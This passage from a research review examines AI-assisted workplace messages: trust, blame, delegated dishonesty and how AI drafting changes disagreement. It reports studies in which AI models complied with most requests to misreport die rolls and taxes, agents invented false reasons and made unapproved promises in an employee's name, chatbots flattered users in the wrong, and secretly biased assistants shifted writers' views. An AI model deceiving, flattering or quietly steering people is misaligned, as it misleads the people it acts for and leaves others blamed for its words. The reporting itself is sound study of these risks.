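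Bogliacino and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they asked specifically how many players would roll, the answers fell by 6 points and trusting behaviour fell by 5, so what people said roughly matched what they did. In Bradley's slider experiment, however, recipients acted with more trust when promises were hard-won but didn't report believing them more. Even a question that closely matches the behaviour can therefore miss part of what motivates people.

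Demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, are another possible explanation. A questionnaire that mentions AI and then asks how honest the sender seems gives participants a strong hint, and they lose nothing by following it. None of these experiments tested for demand effects by varying the hint, but their indirect evidence suggests that demand effects are not the whole explanation. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew about the AI made separate choices for human and AI partners, which was also a strong hint. Many still treated the AI worse, even though they could lose money by doing so.

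Knowing that someone used AI may also matter less than knowing that she chose to use it. Dvorak and colleagues partly tested this by having ChatGPT take over at random for some players and letting others decide whether to delegate to it. They combined participants' choices across the games into an index, with higher scores for choices that raised the players' earnings.

| | Partner decides personally | ChatGPT decides | Difference |
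|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT takes over at random | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Partner chooses whether to delegate | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The gap was twice as large when partners could choose whether to delegate, because participants were slightly more generous to those who declined and slightly less generous to those who delegated. This resembles the Replicant Effect in the Airbnb experiments. However, how prosocially participants acted towards ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two situations (0.55 and 0.53). An extra penalty for choosing AI is therefore plausible but small, and part of the wider gap may be a reward for not using it.

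Ratings and games usually both involve strangers, and most participants meet the other person only once, so neither feature can explain why the results disagree. Both features matter a great deal, however, when applying either kind of result to an office. Suppose an employee expects people to keep 57% of AI-written promises, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten. If people actually keep 78%, her estimate should rise to about 68% after she sees ten more promises, and to about 73% after thirty more. But a colleague who discovers a broken promise may remember it for longer than this calculation allows for.

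Researchers have begun to study repeated dealings, but not yet this case. Jiang (2025) ran experiments with 975 people in small simulated societies, where a player could choose between human and AI partners in a trust game. A colleague who uses AI differs from an AI agent because she can decide each time whether to honour what the AI wrote for her. Dvorak and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to repeated play, in which people could correct mistaken beliefs about AI.

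The difference between AI drafting a message and AI making the decision may be the most important one. If ChatGPT only writes B's promise, B still has to decide whether to keep it, so A is relying on a person, whereas if ChatGPT decides, A is relying on the software. This would explain why trust fell clearly in Dvorak and colleagues' games but little, if at all, when AI only helped with writing. But the experiments also used different games, and players were told different things about AI. No experiment compared drafting and deciding within a single game, so this explanation is untested.

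### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment could start with Bogliacino and colleagues' game and have every B player send the same short promise, so that wording couldn't affect the results. In one group, B would type the promise. In the others, AI would send it, and either B or the AI would make the decision. B would choose to use the AI in half of these cases, and a computer would assign it at random in the rest. A would know which of these had happened.

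Every A player would rate B and decide whether to rely on him, with half doing the rating first. Each player would also estimate the chance that B would roll, with a bonus for accuracy. This would show whether a specific question measures something that the usual questions about honesty and sincerity don't. The researchers could then change one feature at a time.

| Possible explanation | What to change | Result to expect if it is correct |
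|---|---|---|
| Demand effects | Tell some players that the researchers expect AI to lower trust, and others that they expect it to raise trust | Ratings follow the hint more than money does |
| The choice to use AI | Compare chosen with randomly assigned AI | Trust falls mainly when B chose it |
| Drafting or deciding | Compare an AI promise with an AI decision | Trust falls mainly when AI decides |
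| The level of trust required | Raise A's safe payment from £1.25 to £2 | The same drop in belief changes more or fewer decisions |
| Familiarity | Compare coworkers with strangers | Coworkers react less to the AI |
| Experience | Repeat the game and show A what B chose | The effect shrinks if B proves honest |

A separate game, the dictator game, could test whether AI reduces goodwill as well as belief in someone's honesty. One player decides how much money to give another, and the recipient has no chance to betray the giver. Dube (2025), in *Persuasion Through AI-Enhanced Communication*, registered a plan for such an experiment with 360 participants. It would compare gifts after no message, a human message and a message written with an AI assistant. If givers knew about the assistant and gave less because of it, fear of betrayal couldn't be the reason.

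The main difficulty is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 56% to 51%, the difference in Bogliacino and colleagues' results, researchers would need about 1,560 A players in each group, compared with the 180 or so in that study. The five basic groups would require nearly 8,000, before adding any of the other changes. Pairs of coworkers would be much harder to recruit in such numbers, and their employers might object to an experiment in which staff can earn money by betraying one another.

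## Who is held responsible for AI-assisted messages

Trust concerns what a person will do next, while responsibility comes up once something has gone wrong, as when the manager's chatbot credits her employee with a negotiation that a colleague handled. People might blame the manager less because the software produced the error, or they might blame her alone for something the software did. Researchers have reported both reactions under the same name.

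### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb some of the force and protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

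One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Early news coverage concentrated on the operators, although the plant's managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

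Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people judged them as if they had controlled far more than they did. Identifying a moral crumple zone therefore requires comparing how much blame a person receives with how much control they had.

Suppose an employee has to approve 200 chatbot replies to customers every hour, which gives her 18 seconds for each. If she approves one that promises a refund the firm doesn't owe, and the firm disciplines her for it, she is in much the same position as the operators. The manager's position is different because she had one paragraph to read and could have checked in a minute who handled the negotiation, so it is fair to blame her for the mistake.

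### A conversation that fails

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, applied Elish's term to the reverse case, in which people blame the AI and spare the human. They asked 113 students at an American university to chat by phone with a stranger. After five minutes of small talk, each student ranked nine people for five places in a lifeboat, then had ten minutes to agree on a ranking with the partner. The partner was working for the researchers and either went along with the student's choices or kept rejecting them.

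Some students used WhatsApp, while others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app that offered smart replies. Afterwards the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages totalling 100. Hohenstein and Jung analysed 98 conversations, after leaving out 15 with unusual language. The table shows the average shares for the 48 conversations that failed. The last column leaves out the AI's share and scales up the other two.

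| Who was responsible | WhatsApp | Allo | Allo, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 16.5% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| The partner | 83.5% | 64.0% | 76.1% |
| The AI | not offered | 15.8% | – |

Students also trusted the uncooperative partner more on Allo (an average score of 3.04, compared with 1.92 on WhatsApp). When the conversation succeeded, trust was again higher on Allo (5.76, compared with 4.80), but students assigned the AI almost no responsibility. Hohenstein and Jung concluded that people treat the AI as a participant only when a conversation goes wrong.

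Much of the difference in how the two groups blamed their partners arises because Allo users could also blame the AI, while WhatsApp users could blame only themselves or their partner. If both groups had divided blame between themselves and their partner in the same proportion, but Allo users had first set aside 15.8% for the AI, the partner's share would have fallen from 83.5% to 70.3%. That accounts for 13 of the 19 points that Hohenstein and Jung found. Comparing only the blame assigned to people leaves a gap of 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with 24 students in each group. WhatsApp users might also have blamed the app or the ten-minute limit if they had been given the option.

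The AI's average share of the blame is also misleading, because a few students gave it a large share. When Hohenstein and Jung discarded the top and bottom fifths of the answers, the average fell to 7.5%, so a typical student didn't move a sixth of the blame to the software.

The missing option can't explain the higher trust, because trust scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total. But the apps came from Google and Facebook, and Hohenstein and Jung cite a poll in which people trusted Facebook less with personal information. They doubt that this mattered, because another survey suggested that most WhatsApp users didn't know Facebook owned it. The person playing the partner also knew which app each student was using, although the researchers found no significant differences in how that person wrote.

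The partner never sent one of Allo's suggestions, so the students held the AI responsible for messages it had no part in. They may have had a good reason. Hohenstein and Jung had taken the partner's scripted lines from a collection of smart replies, including "That is wrong" and "I don't understand your question". A student who had just seen Allo suggest phrases in the same style could reasonably suspect that her partner was tapping on suggestions too, and so blame the AI for words she thought it had written.

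The suggestions could also have affected the students themselves. They wrote an average of 149 words on Allo and 183 on WhatsApp, and Hohenstein and Jung suspect that seeing many cheerful suggestions made them more trusting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that smart replies can ease a quarrel than that senders can avoid blame by using AI.

### Compared with whom?

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with a modern chatbot, but newer studies of responsibility have dealt with the missing option in two ways.

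*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but it was unclear which member was at fault. One member was human, and the other was either a second human or an AI. Participants rated the first human's responsibility from 0 to 100.

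Participants held the human team member more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points. For a mere filing error, the case closest to the manager's mistake, the ratings were 65.0 with an AI teammate and 53.8 with a human one. The difference remained even when participants imagined being the team member themselves and could have protected themselves by blaming the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people think an AI follows its instructions and limits, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. Participants' ratings of autonomy fit this explanation. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but they found the same pattern in four experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

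This appears to contradict Hohenstein and Jung because the two teams made different comparisons. Suppose people would assign the manager 100% of the blame for the misplaced credit if she had written the email alone, 85% if a chatbot had drafted it, and 70% if her assistant had. Someone comparing the first two numbers would conclude that AI reduces her blame, while someone comparing the last two would conclude that AI increases it. Involving anyone else gives people another party to blame, but they seem to blame an AI less than they would a person.

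An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) supports this. Adding a developer to a story about a harmful outcome lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their judgments of the AI. The involvement of the company that made the chatbot might therefore reduce blame on the manager more than the chatbot's own involvement does.

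Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame when they can no longer blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two invented cases each, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

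In the first round, 36% of jurors put some blame on the AI. As in the failed conversations, most people blamed the software only a little or not at all. In the second round, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user rather than the company in between 27% and 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. The range is wide because there are several ways to calculate how much of the AI's share each party received.

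The same people answered twice, so differences between groups can't explain the result, though they might in the 2020 experiment. But everyone answered in the same order, and some jurors may have changed their answers just because they had reconsidered the case.

Small shifts in blame can have large consequences. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim has lost $100,000 and is 1% at fault. The victim recovers $99,000 under one American legal rule and nothing under another. Few offices have rules this harsh, but recipients can be blamed there too. In the kidnapping case, one victim had failed to check that the call was real. An employee who acts on a wrong figure in an AI-written email may likewise be told she should have checked it.

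### How much help the sender had

Most of these cases involve a joint decision or an accident. Writing help is different, because the writer asks for it and can reject it. In a survey experiment, 602 people judged an author who had received a low, medium or high amount of help with a short novel from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how responsible participants held the author for the book, but the type of helper did not. However, they gave a human helper more credit and responsibility than an AI that had provided the same help.

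If the findings about the novel apply to email, a manager who leaves most of the writing to a chatbot will seem about as responsible for the message as one who leaves it to a human assistant. But the assistant can be held partly responsible too, whereas some of the responsibility for the chatbot's part is left unassigned. This fits poorly with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that the human took on more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The results may differ because nothing had gone wrong with the novel, and people may be content to leave responsibility unassigned until there is harm to account for.

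The results can also depend on how a study measures responsibility. If participants must divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties, assigning more to the AI means assigning less to someone else, whereas rating each party separately lets them hold everyone responsible, or no one. An employer who wants to know whether staff excuse a colleague for an AI's mistake should therefore ask about the colleague separately, and ask the same question about a colleague whose human assistant made the mistake.

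(These studies concern who gets the blame for a message. Where the message itself blames someone, Khadpe and colleagues concluded that an AI label makes it weaker evidence that its sender is cold.)

### Instructions that leave room for cheating

A sender who expects to share the blame may also behave worse. Delegation could have this effect long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose someone else to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose the people who would give least, and donations fell. This let them keep more money without making the selfish decision themselves.

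Cheating is uncomfortable because people who cheat have to see themselves as dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that people should feel less of this discomfort when they can get a machine to cheat without spelling out how. They tested this by varying how people gave the machine its instructions.

Köbis and colleagues showed participants ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. The researchers then counted how many had been fully honest.

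| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2" | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to use the program. About half did.

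The vaguer the instruction, the less honest people were. Only 15% of people who used the dial counted as honest, though many of the other 85% cheated only a little. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. People who chose at random from the three sets of examples would have counted as honest 33% of the time. Some of the gap between the methods therefore comes from the number of dishonest options. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, and the results for the dial held when they changed its labels.

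People usually instruct a chatbot in words rather than with a dial. In a third study, 390 participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and by their own account only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, which is similar to the rate for written rules. The study also found no clear evidence that people asked a machine to cheat more than they asked a human. The most alarming figure therefore doesn't apply to typed requests, at least when it is obvious what a lie would be, as it is when someone reports a die roll. A manager who asks a chatbot to "reassure the client about the delay" gives a much less specific instruction, and if the reply invents a delivery date, she can truthfully say that she never asked for one.

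Köbis and colleagues found a larger difference in whether agents followed the instructions. They paid 975 people to act as agents and gave the same instructions to AI models. Across this task and another in which people could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so current systems may refuse more or less often. The most effective remedy was to end the user's request with an explicit ban on misreporting, which a person who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

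A secretary whose boss tells her to write that a shipment left on Monday, when it is still in the warehouse, may refuse. Even if she complies, she can tell others later. A boss who uses a chatbot instead loses that check on his conduct. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. The boss's request may still be in the chat history when somebody asks how the false date got into the email.

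Although delegation can make people behave worse, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them more cooperative in a game where a group has to work together to avoid a shared loss. Someone who programs an agent in advance to cooperate can't give in to the temptation to stop partway through.

### False statements that nobody requested

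The people in the die-roll studies decided for themselves whether to ask for cheating, but the AI agents now in use can send a false statement under an employee's name without the employee making any such decision. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company on the messaging service Slack, where four employees each left an AI agent to settle who would work on which of two tasks.

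Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in private messages that they avoided another employee, Bob, because of harassment and sexist comments. One of the two had to work with him. The agents could read these messages but had instructions not to reveal anything private. Alice and Carol's only instruction to them was to handle the matter without waiting for approval. During the discussion, another agent kept asking anyone who turned down a task for the actual reason.

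Alice's agent could break her confidence by giving the real reason, hold up the work by refusing to explain, accept the task with Bob against her wishes, or make up a reason. Taraz and colleagues examined 140 such agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download and use. Of the agents, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those 135 gave false or misleading reasons. For example, some claimed that Alice was especially well suited to the other task, when her messages showed that she was unprepared for it.

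Taraz and colleagues made the situation hard to escape by removing a colleague who could have stepped in and telling the agents not to hand the decision to anyone else. The result shows what agents can do under pressure, but doesn't measure how often they deceive people in ordinary work. Agents revealed the secret about 71% of the time when the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, and about 1% of the time when they had a strong instruction to keep it confidential. But most discussions ended without a workable assignment because neither agent gave way.

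Suppose Carol later finds out that the claim about Alice's skills was false. She will probably ask Alice about it, since it appeared under Alice's name. In Bovens's terms, Alice has to explain her conduct to someone who can judge it. But she didn't write the claim, ask for it or see it, and the true explanation is what she wanted to keep private. If her colleagues conclude that she lied, she is in what Elish called the moral crumple zone.

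Some agents also promised favours on their employee's behalf without anyone's approval, such as helping the other data scientist with a review. It is hard to say who made these promises. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue that ChatGPT can't promise or assert anything, because it has no beliefs or intentions and can't take responsibility for what it produces. If they are right, the agent's offer is a promise only if Alice authorised the agent to make promises for her when she let it use her account. Carol has good reason to think Alice did, while Alice has good reason to think she didn't, because she asked for help with a schedule.

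### Why managers hesitate to let AI speak for them

Managers are somewhat reluctant to hand over their conversations to AI, although they seem to worry more about appearing not to care than about false statements. In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues ran four studies, with 2,507 participants in total, on whether leaders would let an AI assistant communicate with their staff. The studies covered only delegation, not help with drafting.

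In the first study, 206 American managers said they would use an assistant to ask their staff for feedback 44% of the time on average. That is a lot of these conversations to delegate, though Raveendhran and colleagues count it as reluctance because it is below 50%. When the managers explained why they would sometimes not use the assistant, 53% mentioned showing care for their staff and 28% mentioned keeping control.

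The second study tested both reasons in an experiment. Its 1,199 participants imagined managing a team of twenty and saw a ChatGPT reply to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Those who saw a warm reply would use the assistant 32% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw a distant one. Full customisation had a smaller effect (29% with it, 24% without).

The third study compared an AI assistant with a human one, because managers might dislike having anyone else speak for them. The 302 managers would let a human assistant handle 49% of their routine communication and an AI assistant 41%. They expected to look less caring with the AI than with the human, but not to have less control.

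The topic mattered far more than either of these. In the fourth study, 599 managers who believed they were about to lead a real team chose how to collect feedback on six subjects. They chose the AI 71% of the time for operational subjects such as deadlines, and 31% of the time for sensitive ones such as bullying. Managers are therefore willing, even keen, to delegate conversations in which they don't need to show that they care.

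This caution may protect employees less than it seems to. In the second and third studies, Raveendhran and colleagues told participants that the staff would know they were dealing with an assistant. A manager worried about appearances has less reason to hold back when nobody can tell that AI wrote her message. The participants who cheated at dice through a program also had no colleagues whose opinion they needed to consider.

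Sensitive conversations are also hard to identify in advance. Assigning tasks was one of the operational subjects that managers were happy to leave to AI, and it is what Alice and Carol delegated. The question became sensitive only because of what had happened with Bob, which their manager may not have known about.

### Rules about who answers

Institutions can avoid some of these arguments by deciding who is answerable before anything goes wrong. Academic publishers had to do so within months of ChatGPT's release, when researchers began to list it as an author. Social Science Space (2023) reports that Nature's first rules barred AI tools from authorship because a tool can't be accountable for the work, while Science's also banned any text generated by AI tools.

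The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took a position closer to Nature's. According to Practical Ethics (2024), it allows researchers to use AI if they disclose how they used it, but doesn't allow AI to be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Practical Ethics questions this, pointing out that AI can already raise objections to an argument and answer them, which in some fields would earn a person authorship. That is a fair point about credit, but readers also use a byline to find out whom to ask when a figure looks wrong, and a chatbot can't usefully answer that question.

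The same rule, that whoever signs a message answers for all of it, would suit most AI-assisted email. Under this rule, the manager can't excuse the misplaced credit by saying that she never typed the sentence. The rule is fair to her because she can read the draft before she sends it, and it gives her a reason to do so.

It would be less fair to Alice, who had no chance to read anything. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Colorado law, passed in 2026, that takes a different approach. It covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems have influenced, and divides the fault between the system's developer and the company that deployed it, according to how much each contributed. The law doesn't deal with Slack messages, but an employer could apply the same idea to them. Alice would answer for the instruction she gave, and the firm for letting an agent post in her name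 without showing her the message first.

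## How AI drafting changes disagreement between colleagues

Holding senders accountable for their messages helps only if someone is willing to challenge what they say. Suppose a manager emails her team that a product will launch on 1 March, and an employee who has seen the test results thinks it won't be ready. He can reply bluntly, ask a chatbot to make his reply more tactful, or decide that arguing isn't worth the trouble. A pleasant exchange doesn't guarantee that the manager learns about the test results in time, which is what matters most to the firm.

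Good disagreement has four features that researchers can measure.

| Feature | How to measure it | In the dispute over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| People voice their objections | Compare what they think privately with what they tell the group | He tells her that he expects the product to fail |
| They give reasons | Count the claims that come with evidence | He attaches the test results |
| They state opposing views accurately | Ask each side whether the other has described its view correctly | He can explain that she chose the date to suit a customer |
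| The group decides better | Compare the decision with a known right answer or with later results | The product works when it ships |

These features concern disagreement about a task, whereas personal conflict is about the people involved, as when he thinks she is careless and she thinks he is negative. An argument about the task can turn personal if she reads his criticism of the date as criticism of her competence. A more tactful email might prevent that but might also hide how serious his objection is. A study that measures only politeness can't distinguish between these outcomes.

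### Softer wording

Some of the best evidence that AI can improve a tense exchange comes from politics. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, recruited 1,574 people to discuss gun laws online, pairing those who wanted stricter laws with those who didn't. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 regularly offered one person three rewordings of a message before they sent it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The person could send one, edit it or keep the original. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

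The tool mainly benefited the person talking to its user. People whose partner had received at least one set of suggestions rated how understood and respected they felt 4 percentage points higher than people in pairs without the tool. Their willingness to respect political opponents in general was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher if the partner had received all four planned sets. The people who used the tool also became more respectful of opponents, but they didn't rate the conversation any higher. Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that the tool changed anyone's views on gun laws, and no sign of the other effects when they followed up nearly three months later.

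This experiment measured whether people felt understood. It did not measure how rigorous their arguments were or whether they reached a solution, which Argyle and colleagues acknowledge other research on deliberation often records. A person may also feel understood by a partner who has taken in nothing, if that partner clicks on GPT-3's restatement of the person's point without thinking.

Argyle and colleagues found that the new wordings covered the same topics as the originals, but a rewording can weaken an objection without changing its topic. For example, "This launch will fail" and "I have some concerns about the timing" are both about the launch.

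Suppose ten engineers email their manager about a product's launch date. Two expect the product to fail and eight have minor quibbles. If they write their own emails, she can probably tell the warnings from the quibbles. If a chatbot rewrites all ten to express "some concerns", she has no reason to think any particular email has more than a 20% chance of being a serious warning.

### When the tool changes the argument

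AI models can change a writer's argument even when asked only for light edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The revised sentence still concluded that America wasn't ready, but the reason it gave now favored the cars.

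The students' own revisions were small and took their essays in different directions, while the AI models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction. The models added both positive and negative emotional words, so they didn't simply make the essays milder. They also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions and tended to remove personal anecdotes. That could weaken an objection at work, where "I ran the test twice and the pump failed both times" may be the most useful sentence in the email. The models were small and have since been surpassed, so newer ones may follow editing instructions more faithfully.

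Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 1.69 times as high among heavy users as among people without a chatbot. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one.

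Participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so the result doesn't prove that it made them neutral. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness has less reason to write the essay themselves. An employee who already knows that the product will fail may be harder to move towards a neutral position.

Peer review is a closer parallel to work, because a reviewer's job is to find fault with a colleague's paper. A detection tool classified 21% of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI-generated and human reviews of about 9,000 papers that had received at least one of each. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the paper was clear and important.

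Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain why the AI-generated reviews gave higher scores. The choice of reviewers might explain it, since someone who breaks the rules to save time may also be less critical. The comparison also doesn't show which scores were more accurate. But an editor who relied on the AI-generated reviews would have seen less disagreement with the authors than one who relied on the human reviews.

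The writing tool can also change what its user believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

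The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported its side. People who spent four to six minutes on the post were also affected, though less than those who rushed, so the effect wasn't only due to people accepting suggestions to finish quickly. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help. The shift in attitudes was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

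*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result from two newer experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and they moved further than when people only read its suggestions as ordinary text, so writing the argument seems to matter as well as seeing it. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect, which suggests that employers probably can't solve the problem just by warning staff.

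Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the newer experiments covered topics including the death penalty and standardised testing, and suggests that such influence may not matter much in a banal email. Most office email is banal. But people also write to colleagues about whether to dismiss someone or close a branch, and they may not have settled views before they start writing.

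In both sets of experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, but ordinary tools can also lean one way. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes a study in which language models changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the meaning. Several models tended to push posts in similar directions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

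When colleagues adopt the same chatbot's views, the group's decisions can get worse even if no individual's judgement does. Suppose five colleagues vote on whether the product will be ready, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, because it is still right when one or two people are wrong. Now suppose three of them adopt the view of the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. Those three always vote together, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. The team also looks more united, which may make the manager more confident in the decision.

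### Advice that only one side hears

An employee who has quarrelled with his manager may ask a chatbot which of them was right before he replies to her. The chatbot has only his account of the quarrel, and it may flatter him or agree with him too readily, which researchers call sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers of the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

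The researchers ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined a conflict in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares those who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

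| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real past conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The most realistic experiment, a live chat about a real conflict, is the best guide to what happens at work, and it produced the smallest effects. The advice also affected participants' messages to the other person, in which 50% apologised or admitted fault after endorsement, compared with 75% after criticism. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source changed the effect on people's judgements. Participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to consult it again, so an employee is unlikely to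 notice that its advice is making the quarrel worse.

These differences don't show how consulting a chatbot compares with consulting nobody. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap could therefore come from the critical AI making people more willing to apologise. If so, a chatbot that challenged its users could help colleagues make up.

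Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, and flattery could affect disagreements about a task differently. If a chatbot tells a nervous employee that his worry about the launch is justified, he may be more likely to raise it, which would improve the first of the four features of good disagreement. But the flattering replies in the study were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so he might also be less able to explain why the manager chose the date. If she has consulted her own chatbot, both will arrive at the meeting more confident without having heard the other's case.

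### A mediator that hears everyone

AI that receives both sides' views can have the opposite effect. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows members the top statements. Members rank these, privately criticise the winner, and receive revised versions.

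The developers trained the system to win the approval of a whole group, whereas a chatbot advising one person has to please only that person. In one experiment, the system competed with human mediators. The researchers had trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. But the mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than a skilled mediator.

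Group members' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a five-person group scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. Average agreement rose by about 8 points, which is equivalent to one in every five such groups moving from a three-to-two split to four-to-one.

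Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But those members couldn't discuss the opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI would do better than a good meeting. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won. Collecting private opinions and revising a common statement may matter more than who writes it.

A computer analysis suggests that the system's statements did reflect dissent. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, after they had criticised the first. Even so, members' own views were more likely to move towards the majority than away from it.

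Tessler and colleagues did not test whether the groups reached better decisions. Most of their questions were about political values and had no agreed right answer, but the launch date depends partly on a fact. If four people who haven't seen the test results persuade the fifth to accept 1 March, agreement rises but the product still fails. The system doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

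Hierarchy also makes the procedure harder to use at work. Private criticism could help a junior employee who would never contradict his manager in a meeting. But in a team of five, the manager may recognise his objection from its content, especially if it relies on test results that only he has seen. The Habermas Machine gives every member an equal vote, while the manager can overrule her team and will later decide on their pay.

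### Objecting to a colleague or a boss

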